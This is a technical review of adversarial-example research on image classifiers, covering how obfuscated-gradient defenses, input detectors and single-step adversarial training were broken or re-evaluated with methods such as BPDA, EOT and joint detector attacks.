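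One weakness of this comparison is that the attackers' new techniques repair gradients that a defense has disrupted, so they offer little against a network whose gradients are already usable. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) provides a useful second test because its attack doesn't use the network's gradients and doesn't need redesigning for each defense. The attack draws 300 candidate images around a center point, checks how close each comes to fooling the network, moves the center towards the more successful ones, and repeats this up to 600 times.

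This attack fooled the PGD-trained network on 47.9% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 46.9% for a gradient-based attack. It succeeded on every image against LID, input transformations, and thermometer encoding without adversarial training, and on 96.5% against random resizing. Li and colleagues took their copies of these four defenses from the 2018 study, so any mistakes there would have carried over, but they got the PGD-trained network from its designers.

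### A stand-in for the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. A defense shatters the gradients when it contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding. It makes them stochastic when it draws new random numbers for each run. When it runs a long loop, the gradients can vanish or explode, because each pass multiplies them by another factor until they shrink towards zero or grow out of range.

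To get around shattered gradients, the study used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the loss from the image, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the image, multiplying the layers' derivatives along the way. If one layer's derivative is zero, the whole product is zero. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function that gives similar outputs.

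Bit-depth reduction, for example, stores pixel values more coarsely. Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel. Its loss rises by 0.05 for each increase of 1 in the pixel's value, and it gives a wrong label when the value is above 125. Before the classifier sees the pixel, the defense rounds the value down to a multiple of 32. The pixel starts at 124, and the attacker may change it by up to 8, to anywhere from 116 to 132.

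The defense turns 124 into 96, as it does every value from 96 to 127. A tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the pixel. An attacker using BPDA also computes the loss at 96, because that is the value the classifier receives. But on the backward pass, the attacker treats the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives it a derivative of 1. The gradient is then 0.05, and PGD raises the pixel. With a step size of 2, the pixel goes to 126 and then to 128. The defense now passes on 128, and the classifier gives the wrong label.

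Keeping the real defense on the forward pass matters. An attacker who dropped the rounding from both passes would see a wrong label at 126 and might stop there, even though the defended classifier still receives 96 and labels the image correctly. Athalye and colleagues report that using the stand-in on both passes was useless against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

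For any preprocessing step g that returns something close to its input, the approximation at an image x̂ is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

where f is the undefended classifier. In practice, the attacker runs the defense on the image, computes the ordinary gradient at the result, and applies it to the original image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them.

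This was enough against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, two of the five input transformations in the study. It also worked against PixelDefend, which changes pixels one at a time, using a model of image probability to look for the most probable image within the limit. PixelDefend's designers had dismissed attacks on the complete system because gradients would vanish on the way back through this long procedure and take too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems by leaving the procedure out of the backward pass.

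Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in, because its output has a different form from its input. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was supposed to stop networks from behaving almost linearly, because that behavior lets many small changes to an image add up. But each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a single pixel value and is flat everywhere else. The attackers replaced each jump with a ramp that stays at zero up to that value and then rises with the pixel value.

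The results in *NATTACK* illustrate how little the encoded network's output responds to small changes in the input. ZOO, an older attack, estimates gradients by making such changes and measuring their effect on the output. It fooled the network on 0.0% of images, presumably because changes that small rarely cross a level. The attack by Li and colleagues tries more distant images and fooled the same network every time.

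### Averages over random runs

Against randomized defenses, the attackers used expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017 and which replaces the gradient of one run with an average over several. It works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation of the image, and E is the average over the transformations the defense might draw. At each step, the attacker samples a few transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves the image in the average direction.

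One of the ImageNet defenses scales a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros to 331 × 331, placing the image at a random position. This allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of these combinations, and the model still classified 32.8% of images correctly. The attack images worked for that set but often failed on other combinations. An attacker can account for the full range without trying every combination, although the designers wrote that an attack over many more would be "computationally impossible". Sampling a few new combinations at each step gives a rough estimate of the average gradient, and the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

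With EOT, Athalye and colleagues made the classifier output the target label for every image. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs.

EOT also defeated random cropping and rescaling, another of the input transformations. Of the remaining two, one deletes random pixels and fills in the gaps, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of unaltered photographs. Both involve random choices and steps without a derivative, so the attackers combined EOT with BPDA. The designers of these transformations had failed to break them with white-box attacks and attributed this to the hidden random numbers. EOT averages over the random choices, so an attacker doesn't need to know those numbers.

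Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) moves the randomness inside the network. At each layer it randomly sets some internal values to zero, with larger values more likely to be kept, and scales up the remaining values to compensate. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of their attack and reported an accuracy of 0%.

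The attack on SAP was tested on a faulty copy of the defense. Dhillon, one of SAP's designers, and Carlini, one of its attackers, later explained the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The real defense averages the network's output over many runs, but the copy did not. To keep the copy's accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%, Carlini had doubled the number of random draws that decide which values are kept. For a value of average size in a wide layer, this raises the chance of being kept from about 63% to about 86%, so the copy was considerably less random than the original.

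When Dhillon and Carlini ran the 2018 attack on the correct version, it reached its target label on fewer than half of the images, even after 10,000 steps. They then built adversarial examples on the same network without pruning, and these worked on the defended network 70% of the time. As with defensive distillation, the attack that ignored the defense did better than the one that took it into account. They therefore used BPDA in a new way, with pruning on the forward pass and none on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

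The 2018 conclusion that SAP was broken was therefore correct, but the attack used to reach it didn't work on the real defense. If the attackers had copied SAP correctly and given up after their first attempt, they would have listed it as a survivor. Dhillon and Carlini say they could find the error only because both papers had released their code. They also warn that because BPDA uses an incorrect gradient, it often weakens an attack unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

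### Defense-GAN and LID

Defense-GAN trains a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, the defense searches for the z that makes G(z) closest to x, then gives G(z) to the classifier. This is meant to remove the adversarial changes, assuming no z can produce them. The search takes many steps of gradient descent, and computing a gradient for the attack requires backpropagating through all of them.

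The designers tried an attack of this kind with no limit on the size of the change. It fooled the strongest version of their defense on fewer than 5% of images and the weakest on 30%. With no limit, an attacker could replace an image of a 3 with an image of an 8, so a working attack should succeed every time. Athalye and colleagues took the low rates as a sign that the gradients were broken.

Their third technique, reparameterization, avoids the search by changing the variable. The attacker looks for a suitable z instead of a suitable image:

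min_z ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the picture close to the original. The second uses an attack loss ℓ that is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c sets the balance between the two. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. A perfect search would return the attacker's picture unchanged, because the generator can produce it exactly. The attack found such a picture for every image, with changes on average only 1.46 times as large as those that fool an undefended classifier.

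But these pictures did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and returns a slightly different picture from the one it receives. The attackers then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 55%, with changes up to 2.7 times as large as the average for the undefended classifier, and they describe the result as a partial break. The remaining robustness seems to come from errors in the search, which the designers would presumably want to remove. Athalye and colleagues put accuracy under the defense's underlying principle at 0%.

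LID measures how an image lies among its neighbors. The comparison uses the network's internal values for each image, at each layer. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from the image to its k nearest neighbors in a batch of ordinary images, then

LID = −1 / ( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )

This gives about 1.4 for three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 7.1 for neighbors at 3, 3.5 and 4. The value is high when the nearest neighbors are all about equally far away. The LID paper reported much higher values for adversarial images than for ordinary ones and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart.

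They also tried to evade this detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's loss. The attack never succeeded, even though it could again change the image by any amount. The penalty's gradient is computed from the image's current neighbors, but other images become its neighbors as it moves, so following the gradient doesn't reliably lower LID.

Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, using changes of at most 0.015. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as harmless, compared with 98% of ordinary images. The paper's summary instead gives an accuracy of 5% at the larger limit of 0.031. The two figures can't both be right for the same attack and classifier, since a larger limit can only help the attacker, but both are close to zero. Because LID was never proposed as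 a defense, it's fairer to say that the study broke six defenses out of eight.

### Adversarial training combined with other defenses

Some designers also applied their defenses to adversarially trained networks. If the two protections added up, the combination should be more robust than adversarial training alone.

Thermometer encoding seemed to make adversarial training much more robust. Ordinary PGD can't run directly on the encoding's zeros and ones, so Buckman and colleagues wrote a replacement, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). A network adversarially trained with seven steps of LS-PGA had 80% accuracy under that attack, compared with 46% for PGD training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then lowered it to 30% with BPDA, which made the combination less robust than adversarial training without the encoding.

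On a network that used the encoding without adversarial training, LS-PGA reduced accuracy to 50%, while BPDA reduced it to 0%. Adversarial examples therefore existed for every test image, but LS-PGA failed to find them for half. An attack this weak is a poor choice for the inner maximization, since the network learns only from the adversarial examples that the attack finds.

The 30% figure was still too high. Li and colleagues fooled this network on 91.2% of the images it had classified correctly, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. Buckman and colleagues' own tests had suggested that their white-box attack was weak. It reduced accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, without knowledge of the encoding, reduced it to 67%.

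Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend, which cleans inputs, in front of an adversarially trained network and found that it added no robustness. Once an attack gets past the cleaning step, only the network's own robustness is left.

Parametric noise injection, a later defense, followed the same pattern. It adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values, and its designers combined it with adversarial training. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with perturbations limited to 4/255. An adversarially trained network without noise had an accuracy of 50.9% under ten-step PGD. Adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.6%, but accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise, when the attack averaged its gradients over 25 runs.

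Parametric noise injection had passed a checklist that designers took from the 2018 study. Athalye and colleagues had described five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
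- A larger limit doesn't make attacks more successful.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" listed five signs of obfuscated gradients and cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but several later papers treated the absence of all five as proof that a defense was sound. Defenses that add another component, such as random noise, to adversarial training are probably the hardest cases for such a list. The noise only has to weaken PGD somewhat to produce an apparent gain of ten points. PGD still works well enough on the underlying network to beat one-step attacks and random sampling, so none of the signs appears. A better test is to compare the network with and without the extra component, using an attack adapted to that component.

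### The low claim for cascade adversarial training

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) first train one network on one-step adversarial examples, then run an iterative attack on it and store the resulting images. A second network trains on these images, together with one-step examples made against its own current weights. An extra penalty keeps the second network's internal values for an image close to those for the altered version. Unlike in PGD training, the iterative attack never runs against a network that is still training.

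Na and colleagues' best cascade network classified 91.5% of unaltered images correctly. When an iterative version of FGSM changed pixel values by up to 4 out of 255, accuracy fell to 42.5%. The team also reported a test on 100 images using the Carlini–Wagner attack, a stronger method that searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The network classified only 15 of those images correctly.

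Athalye and colleagues could not improve on the Carlini–Wagner result that Na and colleagues had reported, so the claim stood. If Na and colleagues had stopped after iterative FGSM, they would have claimed 42.5% accuracy for the same network, and the Carlini–Wagner result would have refuted that claim by a wide margin. A weak defense can therefore have a claim that survives. At the same perturbation limit, PGD training has an accuracy of over 70%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, whose claim the study refuted, still had 30% accuracy under BPDA at twice that limit.

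The 10-point threshold also makes low accuracy claims harder to refute. A later attack refutes a claim of 15% only if it brings accuracy below 5%.

That may since have happened. The attack by Li and colleagues succeeded on 97.7% of the images that a cascade network had classified correctly, which leaves an accuracy of about 1.7%. They obtained the network from its designers, but it classified only 75.6% of unaltered images correctly, so it was apparently not the one behind the claim. The original figure is also imprecise, since a result of 15 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 9% to 23%. It isn't clear how thoroughly Athalye and colleagues tested the method, because their released code contains no attack on it, as Li and colleagues mention. If Li and colleagues' result applies to the original network, PGD training is the only one of the nine whose claim has held.

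## Detectors of adversarial inputs

Detectors are meant to reject altered images, which seems easier than labeling them correctly. LID was one such detector, and by 2017 there were many others. Outside researchers attacked ten detectors that year and four newer ones in 2021, and got past all fourteen.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took the first seven papers to propose detectors, which contained ten methods between them. They tested the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

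- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training images.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector.

The attacks were targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks, which minimize the change to the input instead of keeping it within a fixed limit. A detector is therefore useful to the extent that it increases the change needed for an attack to succeed. Without a detector, the average ℓ2 size of a successful change on MNIST was 2.05.

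| Family | What the detector examines | Zero-knowledge attack | Average change in a perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | The image, with "adversarial" as an eleventh class | 98.5% detected on MNIST | MNIST: 2.26 |
| Second classifier | The image, using a separate yes-or-no network | 98% detected on MNIST | MNIST: 2.31 |
| Second classifier | The classifier's inner layers | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.227, up from 0.169 |
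| Principal components | The image's last components | Detected on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, size not given |
| Principal components | Only the first components, which the classifier uses in place of the image | Not reported | Smaller than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components | The inner layers, in a chain of tests | False alarms on 92% (MNIST) and 98% (CIFAR-10) of images | No such attack needed |
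| Statistical test | A whole batch of images at once | No difference found | No such attack needed |
| Statistical test | Kernel density: similarity to training images | Detected on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.81 |
| Altered runs | Dropout: disagreement between random runs | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.68; CIFAR-10: 1.1 |
| Altered runs | A blurred copy of the image | 80% of the weaker attack images lost their effect | No increase |

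Several detectors had seemed effective because their designers tested them against weak attacks. The detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of images made with FGSM or a similarly simple method, but did much worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade it.

Other detectors depended on quirks of MNIST. Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a sum of standard patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. The last patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST, so any attack that brightens them slightly stands out. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border.

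On CIFAR-10, dropout randomization required the largest changes to evade. It runs the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off some units each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. The changes had to be about five times as large as usual, though people still could not see them. On MNIST, the kernel density detector required the largest changes, and these were becoming visible to people. It compares an image's values in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if few are close. The same detector was useless on CIFAR-10 because it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more typical than the originals.

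Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. For the eleventh-class detector, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on half of the training data and attacked the substitute. The resulting images fooled the real system 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because their designers had not released the code. The error in the copy of SAP shows that rebuilt versions can contain mistakes, but such mistakes are unlikely to have skewed most of the seven results in the same direction.

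### The joint attack on classifier and detector

Suppose a detector gives each image a score g and rejects it if the score is above a threshold τ. The attacker now needs an image x′ in the perturbation set S that the classifier gets wrong and that has g(x′) ≤ τ. One way to search for it is to solve

min_{x′∈S} L(θ, x′, t) + λ · max(g(x′) − τ, 0)

The first term is the loss for a wrong label t, which is low when the classifier gives that label. The second is a penalty that is zero when the score is below the threshold, and λ sets its weight. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty of this kind against the kernel density detector.

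An attacker fools a classifier by searching the ball of allowed images for a point where a differentiable function crosses a threshold. If the detector g is also differentiable, it adds a second constraint of the same kind. Fewer images satisfy both constraints, but the attacker can still use gradients to find them. To stop the attack, the detector would have to flag every allowed image that the classifier gets wrong. That is itself a robustness problem, and the detector is usually another neural network with its own adversarial examples.

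Carlini and Wagner made this literal by merging a ten-class classifier and a detector into one classifier with eleven classes. The eleventh score is

Z₁₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

where Z₁ to Z₁₀ are the original scores and D(x) is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the highest of the ten scores is 5. If D is 0.2, the eleventh score is 6 and "adversarial" wins. If D is −0.2, the eleventh score is 4 and the classifier's own label wins. An attacker can run an ordinary targeted attack on the merged network, and against the separate yes-or-no detector this succeeded every time.

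The form of the objective matters a great deal. The same construction failed at first against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the attack images, because the disagreement score varied too widely for any single constant to balance it against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner then removed the score from the objective. They fixed several random dropout patterns and looked for an image that all the resulting networks would mislabel in the same way, since the detector flags only disagreement. This raised the success rate to 98%.

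A weighted sum can also waste the attacker's limited changes. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that the search may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier is still right. They proposed two remedies. The first, selective descent, works on the classifier until it gives the target label, then on the detector, and switches back whenever the label is lost. The second also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. When working on the classifier, it follows

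u = ∇L − ( ∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g

which is at right angles to ∇g. For example, with two pixels, let ∇L = (1, 1) and ∇g = (−1, 0). Descending along ∇L lowers both pixels, and lowering the first one raises the detector's score. The formula gives u = (0, 1), so the attacker changes only the second pixel, which helps to fool the classifier and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score alone.

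They tried this on four detectors published between 2019 and 2021 that nobody had broken. In the designers' own tests, attacks had succeeded at most 2%, 3%, 9% and 13% of the time. With changes of up to 8/255 and a threshold that rejects 5% of harmless images, the new attack produced its target label undetected every time against all four. Three of the tests used the designers' own trained models, but the fourth used a rebuilt detector with a simpler final stage, so it is weaker evidence about the original.

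Neither remedy is always better. At a limit of 0.01, the orthogonal version succeeded only 37.4% of the time against Dense Layer Analysis, one of the four detectors, while selective descent succeeded 83% of the time. A designer who tried only the orthogonal version would have overestimated the detector's robustness at that limit.

### Detection and classification are almost equally hard

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt detectors. Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an image if it accepts the unaltered image with the correct label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. He proves that anyone with a detector robust on a given share of images at distance ε can build a classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust on at least the same share at distance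 ε/2.

The classifier runs the detector on the image it receives and returns the detector's label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the received image for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that one.

For example, if ε = 8 and a pixel was originally 120, the attacker of the new classifier may move it by up to 4, say to 124. The classifier then searches from 120 to 128. Everything in that range is within 8 of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The search always finds a value the detector accepts, because the range includes the original 120. The same argument holds for whole images and for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

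No known method can reliably find an accepted image among so many, so this classifier is impractical, and a good detector doesn't provide a usable robust classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does, and his construction needs no extra data. He concedes that nobody has proved unlimited computation wouldn't help.

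The theorem makes it possible to compare claims about detectors with the much better tested results for classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best adversarially trained one had 30%. Another's was at least 74% on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. That figure can't be right, because an attacker could swap one digit for another. Most of the 14 papers evaluated their detectors only against fixed attacks, and none reported a breakthrough in classification.

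Certified methods can be used to check the theorem because their robust accuracy is proven. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites has 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255, which is close to what the theorem predicts.

His comparison figures are now several years old, but the method still works with newer ones. The best classifier on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 75.28% at 8/255, so a detector scoring much more than 75% at 16/255 would imply a new record for classifiers at 8/255. Even before anyone has written an attack on a detector with such a reported score, it is reasonable to expect that one would probably break it.

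### Attackers who know less or have few queries

Supporters of detectors can reply that real attackers often don't know about the detector or can't run it. The 2017 results partly support this, since several detectors caught most of the images made by an unaware attacker. But the claim that a detector works against unaware attackers is hard to test unless its designers specify the attacks, the limit on changes to the image and the rate of false alarms. An adaptive attack would then fall outside the threat model and couldn't refute the claim, but the claim would no longer apply once someone learned of the detector or trained a similar one.

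A limit on queries is a more promising restriction. An attacker without the model's weights often has to submit thousands of slightly different images and learn from the outputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this series of similar queries instead of examining each image by itself. The system stores past queries and reacts when a new one is too similar to them, for example by rejecting it or banning the account. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), one such system, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

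Stateful detection did not hold up against attacks designed for it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes a strategy called OARS, which uses a system's rejections to learn how the system decides that two queries are similar, then chooses queries just different enough to pass. On several datasets, OARS raised the success rate of existing attacks against recent systems from almost 0% to almost 100%, within a reasonable number of queries.

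Newer systems may do better. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting OARS attacks within three queries on average, with none succeeding. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS still succeeds, but only by adding a lot of noise. In both cases, the designers tested their own system against an attack built for earlier ones. A claim that outsiders could test would be, for example, that an attacker who knows the algorithm, has ten accounts and may send 10,000 queries succeeds on at most 5% of images at 8/255, while the system rejects at most 1% of ordinary queries. Such a claim would still not cover adversarial examples built on a substitute model, which need only one query each.

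### Detectors published in 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no independent attacks on the image detectors published in 2025 or 2026, so it's too early to say whether any of these detectors withstands attack. The evidence comes from designers who ran joint attacks on their own detectors, and the strongest of these results are not encouraging.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) looks for layers of the classifier whose values don't fit those of the last layer, and for outputs that change too much when the image is slightly transformed. On CIFAR-10, its detector ranks AutoAttack images above harmless ones 99.99% of the time. Under the paper's own joint attack, which uses a weighted sum, the system withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had got right, at 8/255 and with 5% false alarms. It withstood the attack with orthogonal steps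 on 34%, so the weighted sum was the stronger method here.

With an adversarially trained classifier behind the same detector, the figure rose to over 93%, again counting only images that the classifier gets right before the attack. If the classifier got 85% of all images right (an invented figure), the system would withstand attack on about 79% of all images, or about 74% after subtracting false alarms. By Tramèr's theorem, that would imply a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is below the 79% he gives as the record at the time. The claim is therefore not implausible, but Yun and colleagues list stronger joint attacks and more restarts as future work.

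*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) comes closer to isolating what helps. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple detectors directly, and 97% to 100% of their adversarial images got past. Their own system leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. Before each update to the verifier, a seven-step PGD attack searches for an image that fools the classifier and also steers the verifier away from the correct label. The verifier is then trained to give that image its correct label. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a low probability.

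Between 51% and 57% of adversarial images from joint attacks at 8/255 got past this system, depending on the dataset. When the training loop did not include the attack, 99.8% got past it on CIFAR-10. The method's new penalty, which makes the training images produce internal activity typical of the classifier, gave no protection, and the verifier detected slightly more ℓ∞ attacks without it.

The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier and has the usual weaknesses of one. It labels 85.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 93% for the ordinary classifier. It was also trained only on ℓ∞ changes, and an attack with ℓ2 changes of up to 3.0 got 96% of its adversarial CIFAR-10 images past it. Even within the ℓ∞ limit, the system stopped only about 43% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The PGD-trained network of 2017, which has no detector, kept about half of its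 correct answers under AutoAttack.

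## Adversarial training variants that failed

In the combined defenses above, adversarial training usually held up better than the components added to it. But some variants of adversarial training have failed under attack, including two that closely resemble PGD training. Single-step training replaces PGD with one FGSM step. Adversarial logit pairing keeps an iterative attack but changes the training loss. Both methods run a fresh attack against the current weights throughout training, so doing that is not enough to make a network robust.

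### How one-step training can go wrong

Single-step training is attractive because it is cheap, taking about a quarter as much computation as training with seven PGD steps.

The training loss on an altered image can be split into two parts:

loss on the attack's image = highest loss in the ball − shortfall of the attack

As in PGD training, the left side can fall because the highest loss falls or because the shortfall grows. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that, for a sufficiently flexible network, both routes lead to a global minimum of the single-step objective, and they call the second route degenerate.

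Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the attacker may change it by up to 8. The loss rises with the pixel's value, and the model gives a wrong label above 126. Because the slope at 120 is upward, FGSM raises the pixel to 128 and fools the model. Training could fix this by moving the threshold above 128, but it could also just reverse the slope between 119 and 121. FGSM would then lower the pixel to 112, where the loss is low, so the training loss would fall even though 127 and 128 still fool the model. A PGD run that happened to start at 123 would follow the normal slope up to 128.

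Training holds the altered image fixed when it updates the weights, so the updates don't directly optimize for a reversed slope. But if training reaches weights that produce one, the loss on FGSM images is low, and later updates have little error to correct.

### Label leaking and masked gradients on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, with single-step adversarial training. They altered half of the images in each batch with one gradient step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one point.

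Kurakin and colleagues reported that an iterative version of the same attack reduced their adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, almost as low as the ordinary network's 0.7%.

They also found that a network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its changes to the image are so predictable that the network can learn to identify the label from them. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that didn't use the correct label.

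Na and colleagues saw label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct labels, and suggested another cause. For some sizes of change to an image, the gradients at the original and altered versions were slightly negatively correlated. A step meant to raise the loss could then lower it, as in the one-pixel example. Either way, an attack that makes images easier to classify is far from the worst case.

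Tramèr and colleagues tested the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained and compared it with an ordinary Inception v3. All the attacks in this table could change each value by up to 16/256:

| Attack | Accuracy of ordinary network | Accuracy after single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One gradient step, computed on a different network | 56.2% | 63.7% |
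| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |

A one-step gradient attack on the adversarially trained network worked better when the attacker computed the gradient on a different network, which is the same sign of gradient masking that defensive distillation had shown. A two-step attack also became stronger when its first step was random, so a first step along the network's own gradient was less useful than a random one. On the ordinary network, the attacker did better using that network's own gradient in both cases.

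The masking arose because the adversarially trained network's loss curved so sharply near each image that its gradients pointed in unhelpful directions. The loss was not flat, as the gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10). Adversarial examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against other networks. They left Inception v4 with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

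### Ensemble adversarial training

The strongest of 20 transferred attacks reduced the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' network to 59.2%. They had expected the network to resist attackers who didn't have its weights, because iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It creates some of the altered training images by attacking other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients.

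This raised Inception v3's accuracy under the strongest transferred attack to 66.6%. A larger network trained the same way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers had no access to the defended models. White-box attacks that were iterative or began with a random step still worked about as well as before.

The result for transferred attacks did not last either. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) computed iterative attacks on one of their own adversarially trained networks and used them to reduce the accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. This 19.5-point loss is well above the threshold for a refuted claim. Tramèr and colleagues had derived a guarantee against future transferred attacks, but it applied only if those attacks were not much stronger than the ones used in training.

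### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often works at first and then fails abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed it on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, measuring accuracy on test images. The collapse came around epoch 23, an epoch being one pass through the training images:

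| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A designer who tested only with FGSM would have thought the network had suddenly become twice as robust. The 86.7% is also slightly higher than the 85.2% that Wong and colleagues measured on unaltered images after a similar training run, so label leaking and catastrophic overfitting may be closely related.

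Gradient alignment measures how much the gradient's direction changes inside the ball:

E[ cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change within the limit, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the ball and about 0 if the gradients are at right angles. If the gradient is constant, FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly. Networks start with high alignment (0.85 in this case), which is why single-step training works at first.

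Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small, noisy changes between neighboring pixels. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

### Random starts, early stopping and gradient alignment

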